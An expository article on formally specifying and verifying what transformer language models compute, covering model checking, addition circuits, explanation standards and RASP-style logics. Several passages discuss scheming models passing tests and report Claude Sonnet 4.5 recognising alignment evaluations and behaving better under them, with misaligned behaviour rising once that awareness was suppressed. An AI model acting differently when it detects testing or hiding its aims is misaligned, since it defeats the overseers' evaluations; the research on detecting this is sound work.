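# Formal access to a language model's logic, and the verification of its internal reasoning

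## What a language model computes, and what can be verified about it

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Almost all current models are transformers, neural networks that perform a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps using a large set of numbers, called weights, that are tuned during training. Anyone who has the weights can repeat each step, but it is much harder to work out from them what rule the model follows when it adds two numbers or closes a quotation mark.

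Researchers who want formal access to a language model's logic want a short, exact statement of the rule the model follows, and evidence that it really works by that rule. They borrow from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks into algorithms people can follow, and from formal verification, which proves properties of programs. The evidence is harder to get than the statement, because different rules can give identical answers to every question in a test.

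### From tokens to a prediction

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and adds a second list that encodes the token's position. The sum starts a running total at that position, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Every later component computes something from that total and adds the result back in. The residual stream at one position holds hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

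The components are arranged in layers, and each layer begins with attention, which moves information between positions. An attention head multiplies the residual stream by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value at each position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one. It then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by another matrix, and adds the result to the current position's stream. Queries and keys determine which positions a head reads from, and values determine what information it copies. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) analyses these two operations separately. At the equals sign in 36+59=, for example, one head could put most of its weight on the 6 and another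 on the 9, which would bring both final digits to the same position.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) follows attention. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes it as two linear transformations with a non-linear function between them, and the model applies it to each position separately. The non-linear function lets the MLP treat different cases differently, but it also makes the MLP hard to analyse. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of most of their study because they had much less success in understanding them. Normalisation steps around attention and the MLP rescale the numbers. GPT-3 stacks 96 layers, each containing attention and an MLP.

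After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream at the final position into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) calls this output the next-token prediction. To write a longer text, a program picks a token, appends it and runs the model again. It can always pick the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling.

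### A program that never had source code

Every step above is arithmetic, so the weights and the architecture together form a complete formal definition of the model. For a given input, they determine every output probability and every activation (the numbers the network computes along the way). But they don't refer to the task, so no matrix entry is labeled "carry" or "opening quote".

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a network's parameters to a compiled binary, its architecture to the processor that runs the binary, and its activations to the contents of memory. Reverse engineers study a program's code rather than run it on every possible input, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their size while the code stays the same length. Olah hopes networks can be understood in the same way, and expects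 this to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program.

The simplest possible transformer shows what a successful explanation of a model's computation would look like. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, only an embedding matrix and an unembedding matrix. Multiplying the two gives a table with a score for every pair of tokens. The model predicts the next token from the current one alone, so the best it can do is approximate how often each token follows the current one. This short description summarizes a matrix that may have billions of entries, although it does not give the value of any of them.

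There is no guarantee that a model with many layers has a readable description of its computation. Programmers write source code and then compile it, so a reverse engineer knows that a readable version once existed. Training produces parameters directly from an objective, and in the words of the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, "there was never anything like source code in the middle". The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) nevertheless describes the field's aim as a complete specification of the network's computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode.

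### Proofs and tests, outputs and internals

Before verifying a claim about a model, one has to define the claim's domain and specification. The domain is the set of inputs over which the claim is supposed to hold, and the specification states precisely what the model, or some part of it, must compute on them. For example, "The model can add" lacks both, but it can be restated as "For every pair of digits from 0 to 9, the model's most probable answer is their sum."

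Evidence for a claim about a language model may be empirical, from running the model on some inputs and counting the results, or formal, from an argument that covers every input in the domain. The claim may concern the model's outputs or the internal computation that leads to them. All four combinations exist, but people often merge the two distinctions by assuming that a proof must be about the model's reasoning or that studying its internal computation must end in a proof.

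Most evaluation of language models is empirical and tests their outputs. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet up to 100 addition problems at each number length and plotted the share of correct answers. An average like this can hide differences between kinds of problem. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) sorted addition problems by their carries. Three checkpoints scored 96.8–100% on problems with a long chain of carries, but only 65.6–73.8% on problems whose digits suggest such a chain without forming one. Column-by-column addition does not obviously explain this gap, since one might expect the long chains to be hardest. The models may be using another method, but the scores are not enough to identify it, and the chain of thought,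 the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, is also output.

### Model checking a text generator

Formal methods can also examine only a model's outputs. Model checking explores the states a system can reach and computes whether the system satisfies a stated property, or the probability that it does. Text generation suits this technique well in principle because it can be treated as a discrete-time Markov chain, in which each state is the text so far, each transition adds one token, and the language model gives the transition's probability. Computer scientists write the properties in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), and a typical query is for the probability of eventually reaching a state with a given label, such as a finished text that breaks a rule.

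The chain's size is an obstacle because any token in the vocabulary could follow any text. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents LLMchecker, a tool that trims the chain. At each step, it keeps the most probable tokens until they reach a cumulative probability α or a maximum number k, and sends the rest to a dead-end state. For the opening "The player won because", with α at 0.8, k at 15 and five further tokens, the chain for Mistral-7B has roughly 255,000 states. LLMchecker computes a 3.65% probability of male-leaning text and a 0.30% probability of female-leaning text.

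Those figures are exact for the trimmed chain but are much weaker evidence about Mistral itself. If every step kept 80% of the probability, five steps would keep 0.8⁵, or about a third, and the rest would go to the dead end without being examined. A result of zero would therefore mean only that no text in the trimmed chain breaks the rule. The results also apply only to the opening phrase tested. When Gross and colleagues replaced "player" with near-synonyms, "athlete" and "champ" led to clearly higher probabilities of male-leaning text than "contestant" and "jock".

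Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, track how much probability trimming diverts. Let K be the probability that the trimmed chain produces a finished text with the desired property, and D the total diverted probability. The true probability lies between K and K + D. K is the lower limit because every text in the chain is a real output with its original probability. The upper limit is K + D because, at most, all the diverted texts would have had the property.

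Spieker and colleagues' main test system is a small GPT-2 model that plans manufacturing. It maps six features of a part to a sequence of operations such as milling or grinding, and only 7,840 different parts are possible. The checkpoint trained on 15% of them gets every held-out test sequence right. Model checking shows that this checkpoint still puts an average of 9.3% of its probability on continuations below the cut-off, which test accuracy doesn't measure because greedy decoding never selects them. Spieker and colleagues then checked a rule that was not part of the training objective, that a plan must start with one shaping operation, followed by any refinements and then any finishing. They required a certified probability of at least 90% that a part's plan is correctly ordered. The share of test parts that met this requirement was 57.6% with 15% training, 97.1% with 30%, and 100% from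 50% on. Missing the requirement doesn't show that a part gets bad plans, because it is unknown which plans the continuations below the cut-off would produce.

When a property fails, model checking can return a counterexample, a specific case that breaks the specification. For example, the checkpoint trained on 1% of the parts can start a plan with five-axis grinding, a finishing operation, before any shaping. That plan has a probability of 0.35%, and greedy decoding never produces it.

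Extraction time rises steeply with scale. Extracting one chain took less than a second for the planner and an average of 485 seconds for an 87-million-parameter molecule generator prompted with one or two atoms. In both cases the checker treats the network as a black box that outputs probabilities, so its guarantee doesn't depend on how the network computes them.

### Two adders with the same answers

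Two programs can add digits in different ways over the same domain, all 100 pairs of digits from 0 to 9. One looks up each answer in a table of 100 stored sums, so for 7 and 8 it finds 15. The other uses the procedure taught in school. It adds the digits in a column and any incoming carry to get a raw sum, writes the last digit of that sum, and carries 1 to the next column if the sum is ten or more. For 7 and 8 the raw sum is 15, so it writes 5 and carries 1, which becomes the leading digit because the next column is empty.

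Both programs are right on all 100 pairs. Because the domain is finite, running them on every pair proves that both programs' outputs meet the specification. No test of outputs on those pairs can tell the programs apart, because their answers never differ.

The procedure and the table differ internally. The procedure computes the raw sum as an intermediate step, so 7+8 and 9+6 share the value 15 at that point. In the table, those pairs lead to separate cells that happen to hold the same number. Erasing one cell makes only one pair fail, whereas disabling the procedure's carry step makes all 45 pairs that sum to ten or more fail. An investigator could also run a test called an interchange intervention, replacing the raw sum 15 with a 12 from another problem, and the procedure would then answer 12.

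The difference matters when the inputs change. Given 47 and 38, the procedure writes 5, carries 1, adds 4, 3 and 1, and returns 85. The table has no entry for this pair. A table covering all pairs of numbers below 100 would need 10,000 entries, and one covering all pairs below 100,000 would need ten billion. A third program that used the small table on each column and ignored carries would answer 75.

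Trained networks can fall between these cases. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) reports that an earlier one-layer model for five-digit addition reached about 99% accuracy but failed on sums such as 77778+22222, where a carry has to cascade through several columns. Only a few of every hundred thousand pairs have a carry that starts in the units and runs through all five columns, so a random test of ordinary size would probably contain none.

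*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that accuracy on addition collapsed as the numbers grew longer, even with a better internal representation of the final digits. Finding tidy number features inside a model therefore doesn't prove that it has a general rule for adding. A model that fails on long numbers may lack such a rule, or it may be unable to represent the longer numerals.

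### Evidence from the inside

To repair the failing adder, Quirke and colleagues trained a two-layer model and studied its circuit, the subset of a network's components claimed to produce a behaviour. They mainly used ablation, which replaces a component's activation with zero, an average or some other value to see what depends on it. They replaced the output of each attention head and MLP, at each token position, with its average over a batch of problems, and found that the model depended on 36 of these outputs.

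The model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to work out whether a carry will reach the first digit before it writes anything. According to Quirke and colleagues, it sorts each pair of digits into one of three classes: a sum of ten or more creates a carry, a sum of exactly nine passes on a carry from the right, and a lower sum stops it. In 44444+55556, the units create a carry and the other four columns pass it on, so the answer starts with 1. Ablations supported this account, and the outputs of several components clustered into the three classes. The model reached 99.9999% accuracy. Quirke and colleagues call the circuits "verified", but in a footnote they define the word as a reliable causal contribution with supporting empirical evidence. They only "posit" that the MLPs combine the classes, and no argument covers all ten billion problems.

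Studies of larger models have looked for similar quantities. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) takes the raw sum and the incoming carry as its variables, and finds that internal states for the same answer digit separate further according to the carry. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* instead reports that three mid-sized models place numbers on a helix and manipulate it to add. Nikankin and colleagues, cited in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, found a bag of heuristics spread over sets of neurons. So in practice, a table and the school procedure are not the only possibilities.

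Formal evidence about a model's internals requires a verifier, a program that proves a property for every input in a domain, finds a counterexample, or fails to decide. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, used one on a model of about 8,000 parameters that chooses a single or double closing quotation mark to match the opening one, over a domain of 128 inputs. Somani kept a circuit of three connections, set the contributions of all others to zero, and wrote the intended rule as a short reference program. The verifier proved that the circuit and the program agree on every input, which running all 128 would also have shown. It also proved that no sufficiently small change to the circuit's final activations alters its choice. Testing each change could not have shown this, because there are infinitely many. On a retrained copy of the model, the verifier returned "unknown" for this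 last property, although no wrong choice turned up.

Somani limits the claim to the declared domain. Even within that domain, a circuit selected only because it agrees with the reference program might not be the mechanism the original network uses.

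## Deciding between an approximate account and an exact specification

An approximate account of a language model can contain some errors, while an exact specification must match the model, or the part it describes, on every input in its domain. An explanation shorter than the weights must either contain some errors or leave out most of the model.

Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, write the approximate option as a formula. To explain a model f around one input, a researcher picks the simple function g that makes this sum as small as possible:

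L(f, g) + λ · Ω(g)

L measures how far g's outputs differ from f's on inputs close to the chosen one, Ω measures how complex g is, and λ sets the weight given to complexity. Raising λ gives a shorter explanation with more errors. For an exact specification, the researcher requires g to match f over the whole domain and looks for the shortest description that does so. Neither version refers to the model's internals, so the table of 100 sums and the school procedure for addition would fit equally well.

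Researchers disagree about which concession to make, and some would rather make neither.

### Understanding the whole network

Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the most demanding goal, fully understanding how neural networks work. Gao, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, points out that behaviour often can't separate two hypotheses about a model. An honest model and a scheming one, which hides its real aims, could pass the same tests. Looking inside could tell them apart, much as a programmer using a debugger can find mistaken assumptions that printing a few values would miss. Gao also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from present ones, and argues that a safety method is more likely to keep working on them, or at least to give some warning before it fails, if people understand why it works. Amodei, writing as Anthropic's chief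 executive in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, wants researchers to understand models before the models become overwhelmingly powerful.

As evidence of progress, Gao compares two sets of circuits. In 2022 researchers traced how a small model finishes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Their circuit contains more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and they didn't attempt to explain the MLPs. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao admits that the comparison is uneven, because the team trained new models to be easier to interpret, whereas the 2022 circuit came from an existing model.

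Full understanding has no rigorous definition, and Gao allows that it may be impossible. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so they have to use weaker ones. One reader commenting on the post objected that people could not answer even single questions about a model perfectly. To be certain of one answer, a person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it, which again requires examining the whole model. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* similarly questions whether a terabyte-sized model has any summary short enough for a person to grasp.

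### Partial accounts judged by their usefulness

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team has given up pursuing near-complete reverse engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Google DeepMind, 2025) recommends judging research by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models where success should be evidence of progress towards a larger safety goal. In his introduction to an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Neel Nanda, who leads the team, Wiblin reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision probably dead.

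Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, supports the change with an example from Anthropic, whose alignment tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers took the difference between the model's activations on prompts about being tested and on prompts about talking to a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They got this result without identifying a circuit or explaining how the model recognises a test.

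In the same episode, the partial account left open whether the subtracted activations themselves contain concepts related to misbehaviour. If they do, the researchers caused some of what they measured. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raises this possibility, calls it unlikely and advises researchers to check for it. A precise account of what those activations do inside the model would answer the question.

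Another reason the team moved towards proxy tasks was its experience with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a small number of more readable features. The team spent much of 2024 working on autoencoders and reduced their reconstruction error, but couldn't say what a lower error was useful for. It learned more from proxy tasks. It had predicted that simple classifiers built on the autoencoders' features would generalize better to unfamiliar data, and mostly they did not. According to Nanda, autoencoders are useful for generating explanations that nobody expected, but simpler methods work better when a researcher already knows which concept to look for.

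The team behind the pragmatic approach thinks networks contain some legible structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. The team is content to ignore the tail or put limits on its effects. This is reasonable for claims about what a model usually does, but it gives much weaker support to a claim that a model never does something, because the exception may lie in the tail.

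*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* replies that the approach will crowd out work on understanding models, because interpretability methods need extra resources and must still compete with simpler methods that never look inside the model. The research that survives will be whatever performs best, even if it explains little. The warning about incentives is fair, but proxy tasks needn't be so narrow. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* counts correctly predicting an intervention's effect as a proxy task, and praises an experiment in which researchers had to discover a goal that others had trained into a model. It also warns that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching explicit admissions and still miss strategic deception.

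### Exact claims about bounded domains

Somani's proof about closing quotation marks takes a third approach. It is meant to show that a given circuit computes a given function for every input in a stated set. Similar proofs might show that, on those inputs, a forbidden token never appears or that repairing one component changes nothing else. Software engineers can likewise prove that one routine in a web browser never writes outside its own memory, which is useful even though most of the browser remains unexamined and they can't prove that it will never crash.

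The best argument for an exact specification is that a single counterexample refutes it, and a verifier can search for one. With an approximate account, a researcher can always treat a case that doesn't fit as part of the error the account allows. An exact specification also doesn't require anyone to understand the rest of the network.

The main limitation of an exact specification is that it can cover only domains that are tiny compared with what people type into a chatbot. Researchers may also choose a domain because a verifier can handle it, which is a poor guide to where a model will fail. Changing the model can make proofs easier, but experiments have measured a trade-off between making circuits sparse and making them exact.

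How exact an account needs to be depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. A developer who wants a model to stop recognising tests can use an approximate account to choose a change, then test whether it works. An auditor who must certify that a model never reveals a password in response to a fixed set of requests needs a result for every request in the set. It is harder to establish whether a frontier model ever schemes, because there are too many possible inputs for a verifier to check, and an approximate account could miss an input on which the model does scheme.

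### Standards for explanations

Researchers also need a way to compare rival explanations of the same model. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that mechanistic interpretability has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe a case where this mattered. Two teams analysing the same algorithmic task proposed mutually inconsistent mechanisms, yet both explanations appeared valid.

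For circuits, the usual standards are faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Let F be a score for performance on the task, M the whole model, C the circuit, and K any set of the circuit's components. The circuit is faithful in its outputs if F(C) is close to F(M). It is complete if removing any K from both the circuit and the model leaves their scores close, so that |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every K. It is minimal if, for every component v of the circuit, there is some K without v such that removing v after K changes the circuit's score a lot.

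A model with a backup component shows why researchers need all three standards of faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Suppose either of two attention heads can copy a name to the end of a sentence. A circuit containing only one of them is faithful because it gives the right name, but incomplete because removing that head breaks the circuit while the full model still works using the other. If the circuit contains both heads, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both can look unnecessary. The minimality test avoids this mistake by removing one head first, after which removing the other breaks the circuit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a circuit can't always meet all three standards at once, and that search algorithms usually find only approximately optimal circuits.

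High faithfulness scores can also mislead. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits from pretrained language models. They replaced the signals from outside each circuit with activations from another prompt, and scored faithfulness by how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the intact model's. They then tested on separate prompts how often the circuit gave the intact model's answer or, on one task, a correct answer. In 13.2–24.4% of pairs of circuits from four automated search methods, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on this second test. Some disagreement is to be expected, because a small change in probability can flip a close decision. The second test also compares behaviour, so it doesn't establish which circuit is closer to the model's real mechanism.

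Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow further standards from the philosophy of science and single out simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important for choosing between explanations. Fruitfulness is the probability that an explanation gives to data that were not available when someone proposed it, whereas accuracy concerns the data it was meant to fit. Simplicity could mean few entities, a short description in bits, or a short program that generates the explanation, and these measures can rank explanations differently. An explanation E is hard to vary if it sits at a local maximum of

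log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc is accuracy and k is complexity. Near such a maximum, no small edit improves the fit by more than it adds in complexity. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, likewise divide an explanation's quality into faithfulness and complexity, and require its account of the parts to be consistent with the model's observed behaviour.

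The longest possible formal specification is the full record of a network's arithmetic on an input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the straightforward explanation. It amounts to a formal proof that the network produces a particular output for that input. It is accurate, precise, consistent, causal and falsifiable. But it isn't simple, because it compresses nothing, or fruitful, because it predicts nothing new. It doesn't unify inputs, because it treats each one separately. It isn't hard to vary either, since a small change to one weight usually makes little difference to performance.

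A short specification, such as the rule for carrying, does better because it is simple and predicts the results of sums that nobody has tested, while still being precise, consistent and falsifiable. But writing a rule formally doesn't make it faithful to the network's internals, or make a circuit complete or minimal. Those properties depend on which components the rule describes and on experiments with them.

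Simplicity can even favour a false explanation. If a network has memorised 100 sums, the school procedure for addition may describe its answers more briefly than a lookup table does, but would misdescribe how the network gets them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard simplicity as a sign of truth only when other things are equal, and here interventions inside the network would give evidence for the table. They find compact proofs promising because the method rewards both accuracy and simplicity.

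### What a checkable claim must state

A claim about a model's internals needs more than a domain and a specification. For an imaginary model that adds two numbers below 100, the table below lists what the claim "The model adds by carrying" must state.

| Part of the claim | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Which inputs the claim covers | All 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, in the format 47+38= |
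| Output | Which part of the output counts | The most probable token at each position of the answer, regardless of its exact probability |
| Mapping | Which components stand for which variables | The output of one named attention head at the equals sign stands for the carry from the units |
| Interventions | Which internal changes a tester may make | Replacing that head's output with its value on any other pair in the domain |
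| Tolerance | How much deviation is acceptable | None: the answer must be the one the rule predicts |
| Coverage | Whether the claim holds on average or always | Every pair and every permitted replacement |

The mapping needs the most care. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers may be able to read a variable from a model's activations even though the model doesn't use it. Ablation can show that a component matters but not what it does, and other components sometimes compensate for its loss. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend stating the component's operation first and deriving predictions from it, including which later quantities should change and which should hardly change. For the imaginary adder, swapping in a carry of 1 should leave the units digit unchanged and raise the tens digit by one, except in sums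 where the extra 1 carries further.

The choice of intervention can change which circuit scores as more faithful. Geng and colleagues tested altered versions of a known circuit that picks a later year than the one in the prompt. When they replaced signals from outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, the worse circuit received the higher faithfulness score in 4.4% of pairs. When they used zeros instead, this rose to 53.4%, with the same pairs and the same test of their behaviour. A claim that a circuit is "faithful" therefore means little without the replacement values. Gao also distinguishes between replacing activations with their average over the task's own prompts and with their average over all the training text, and treats the second as the slightly stronger test.

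A researcher making an exact claim has to specify which output it covers. Two models can choose the same token while giving it probabilities of 51% and 99%, so they agree if the output is the chosen token but differ widely if it is the probability. For real-valued activations, the researcher also has to say how large a numerical difference is acceptable.

Even a claim with all these parts may not capture everything people want from an interpretation. Under causal abstraction, interventions on an algorithm have the same effects as matching interventions inside the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats this as a necessary condition for a valid interpretation, but cites recent work arguing that it isn't sufficient.

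### Most inputs or every input

The last row of the table is easy to overlook because a high average looks like a general result. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) links understanding a network to being able to predict its behaviour, and notes that a circuit can match a model on average without matching it on individual inputs.

Suppose a tester draws 1,280 inputs independently at random from the domain and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹²⁸⁰. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 0.0023. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.23%, since a higher rate would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of samples gives approximately the same limit. A limit of one in a million would require about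 three million samples without a failure.

This limit is the same for a domain of any size, so a larger domain can contain more failures. For five-digit addition, 0.23% of the ten billion pairs is about 23 million. The failures can also be concentrated in a rare kind of problem. For example, the five-column carries that the earlier one-layer adder failed on make up 0.0045% of the pairs, so a model that got every one of them wrong would still have about a 94% chance of passing the test of 1,280 samples.

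The calculation also assumes that the inputs of interest come from the same distribution as the sample, which isn't true when someone deliberately chooses an input such as 77778+22222.

If a tester runs the model on every input in a list of 1,280, no uncertainty remains about its answers to those inputs. This exhaustive check proves the general claim only if the list covers the whole domain. Otherwise, the model's answers to the remaining inputs are still unknown, and if the tester chose the list by hand, the check doesn't even give a statistical bound for them.

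Claims about internals are harder to check exhaustively. The imaginary adder has only 10,000 inputs, but the claim covers replacement values taken from any of them for each input, which gives 100 million combinations. A tester could run that many on a small model. For larger domains, only an argument that treats many inputs together can establish a result for every case.

### When nobody can write the specification

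Addition has a specification that everyone accepts, but most of what people ask of language models does not. Nobody can state precisely which replies to a grieving user are kind, or which summaries of a long report are fair. Critics can therefore argue that formal verification works only where the right behaviour is already clear. A proof that a model meets its specification might even do harm if the specification omits something important and people trust the model because of the proof.

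Guaranteed safe AI, an approach that Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024, would combine a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on it are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI system against both. Its advocates accept that specifications are difficult to write, but they argue that a safety specification doesn't have to describe everything people value. They say it can rule out particular harms in a particular application, and that experts can examine it before anyone relies on it.

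That reply works well for narrow systems. The rule that a manufacturing plan must put shaping before finishing excludes one recognisable kind of bad plan without having to define a good one. The reply works less well for a general chatbot, whose harms often depend on what a reader believes or does next. Excluding those harms requires both a suitable rule and an accurate model of people, and an error in either would weaken the guarantee.

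The objection has less force when the specification describes a mechanism. For example, we can specify that an attention head copies the name that appears only once in a sentence without deciding whether copying it is good. If the description is wrong, a counterexample can show this. It is still uncertain whether the components behind an open-ended reply have descriptions this short, and the messy heuristics that Google DeepMind describes in networks are a reason to doubt it.

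## Choosing a formal language for the model's logic

English is too imprecise for a specification that a verifier will use to check a language model, and Python can express computations that no transformer could carry out in a single forward pass. Researchers therefore write specifications in small languages whose operations resemble those of attention and MLPs, or in logics that can describe what those operations compute.

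The rule "a occurs more often than b" is enough to compare the main candidates. The test string abaab has three a's and two b's, so the answer should be yes.

### RASP and C-RASP

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). A RASP program starts with two sequences, the tokens and their positions, and computes new sequences of the same length. The select operation compares positions with one another and marks which ones to read, as queries and keys do in an attention head. The aggregate operation averages the values at the marked positions. Element-wise operations change each position separately, like an MLP. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) points out that RASP allows only operations that can run in parallel, because transformers process all positions at once. One can work out from a RASP program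 the minimum number of layers and the maximum number of heads that a transformer needs to run it.

A RASP-style program for the example takes four lines:

```
score  = 1 if token is "a", otherwise -1    # 1, -1, 1, 1, -1
all    = select(every position)
mean   = aggregate(all, score)              # 1/5
answer = mean > 0                           # yes
```

An attention head that spreads its weight evenly over the string can do the averaging, and an MLP can do the final comparison.

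Yang and Chiang's variant, C-RASP, counts instead of averaging. As defined in *Counting Like Transformers* (2024), each line of a program produces either a truth value or a whole number at every position. A line can test for a token, combine truth values with "not" and "and", count the positions so far at which something is true, or check whether one count is less than or equal to another. The program accepts a string if its last line is true at the last position. These are the values for abaab:

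| Line of the program | a | b | a | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: number of a's so far | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| B: number of b's so far | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| L: A ≤ B | no | yes | no | no | no |
| D: not L | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

The bottom-right cell is "yes", so the program accepts the string. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) uses the same few operations to recognise balanced brackets.

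### The same rule in logic

First-order logic describes a string by making statements about its positions. For example, ∃i [a(i) ∧ b(i+1)] means that some position holds an a and the next one holds a b. Ordinary first-order logic has no way to say "most positions". Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, use an extension called FO(M), which adds a majority quantifier M. The formula M i. φ(i) is true if φ holds at half or more of the positions. If a and b are the only letters, the example rule is

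¬M i. b(i)

or "it is not the case that at least half the positions hold a b". In abaab, b holds two of the five positions, so the formula is true.

Details like the negation are easy to get wrong. Merrill and Sabharwal describe M i. b(i) as the set of strings with more b's than a's, but under their own definition the formula also accepts ab, which is a tie. The alphabet matters too. If it includes c, ¬M i. b(i) accepts bccc, which contains no a. The rule then needs a conditional majority, taken over only the positions that hold an a or a b. FO(M) can express this, as well as counting quantifiers such as "exactly x positions hold an a".

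The choice between a program and a formula depends on the claim being made about the model. A formula describes which strings the model accepts. A RASP program also lists steps that a researcher can try to match to particular heads and MLPs, so it is more convenient for claims about internals, which need a mapping from components to variables. Merrill and Sabharwal nevertheless recommend FO(M), or an equivalent that is easier to use, for writing programs extracted from transformers. They argue that FO(M) provably covers every transformer of the type they study, and that each part of a formula is a condition on the input text, while a component inside a transformer converts one set of unlabelled numbers into another.

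### Which transformers have a formula

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem applies to log-precision transformers, in which the number of bits per activation may grow with the logarithm of the input length. If such a transformer sorts strings into two classes and uses the same weights at every length, some FO(M) sentence agrees with it on every string.

The assumption about precision is needed because attention heads can average over many tokens. A head that attends evenly to n tokens gives each a weight of 1/n, which rounds to zero when n is large enough if the number of bits is fixed. Real models are far from this limit, since Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that ordinary 16-bit numbers allow a head to attend evenly to about 100 million tokens.

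The proof builds each component of the transformer from threshold gates, which switch on when enough of their inputs are on. Together, these components form a circuit whose depth doesn't depend on the input's length. A result from 1990 shows that FO(M) can express anything such circuits compute, provided a simple enough procedure can generate the circuit for each input length.

The theorem holds in only one direction, and Merrill and Sabharwal believe many FO(M) sentences describe functions no transformer can compute. The theorem extends to predicting a single next token, but the proof fails once a model reads tokens it has generated, so it doesn't cover a chain of thought.

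Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, prove that a simpler kind of transformer can recognise exactly the star-free languages. Each attention head in these transformers reads from only the highest-scoring position, and breaks ties by taking the leftmost or rightmost. Masking restricts each position to attending to one side of itself, excluding itself, and there are no position embeddings. Star-free languages are sets of strings that can be built from single letters using union, concatenation and complement, without an operator for repetition. The set of repetitions of ab is star-free because it contains every string of a's and b's except those that start with b, end with a, or contain aa or bb. The set of strings made of an even number of a's is not star-free.

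The proof uses B-RASP, a version of RASP in which every value is true or false, and linear temporal logic, which can state conditions such as "there have been only b's since the last #". The exact result depends on all the assumptions. If positions can attend to themselves, the transformers recognise fewer languages, and if they have suitable position embeddings, they recognise more. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) shows that C-RASP can recognise an even number of a's only with extra operations on positions.

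The rule "a occurs more often than b" is not star-free, because the difference between the two counts can grow without limit and no fixed amount of memory can store it. So no transformer covered by Yang and colleagues' theorem can apply the rule to strings of every length, although a single ordinary attention head can do the averaging the rule needs. A theorem about what transformers cannot do applies to a particular model only if the model fits the theorem's assumptions.

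More recent work has narrowed the gap between the logics and ordinary transformers. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) notes that first-order logic is enough for hard attention but not for the soft attention of real models, and adds a majority quantifier over pairs of positions. According to *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025), C-RASP can express everything finite-precision transformers compute, and infinite-precision transformers can compute everything C-RASP expresses. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reports that a variant called C-RASP₊ is equivalent to fixed-precision transformers. It also describes an efficient way to turn any C-RASP formula into a C-RASP₊ formula that agrees with it on all strings up to a chosen length, so the difference between the two matters less when input length is bounded.

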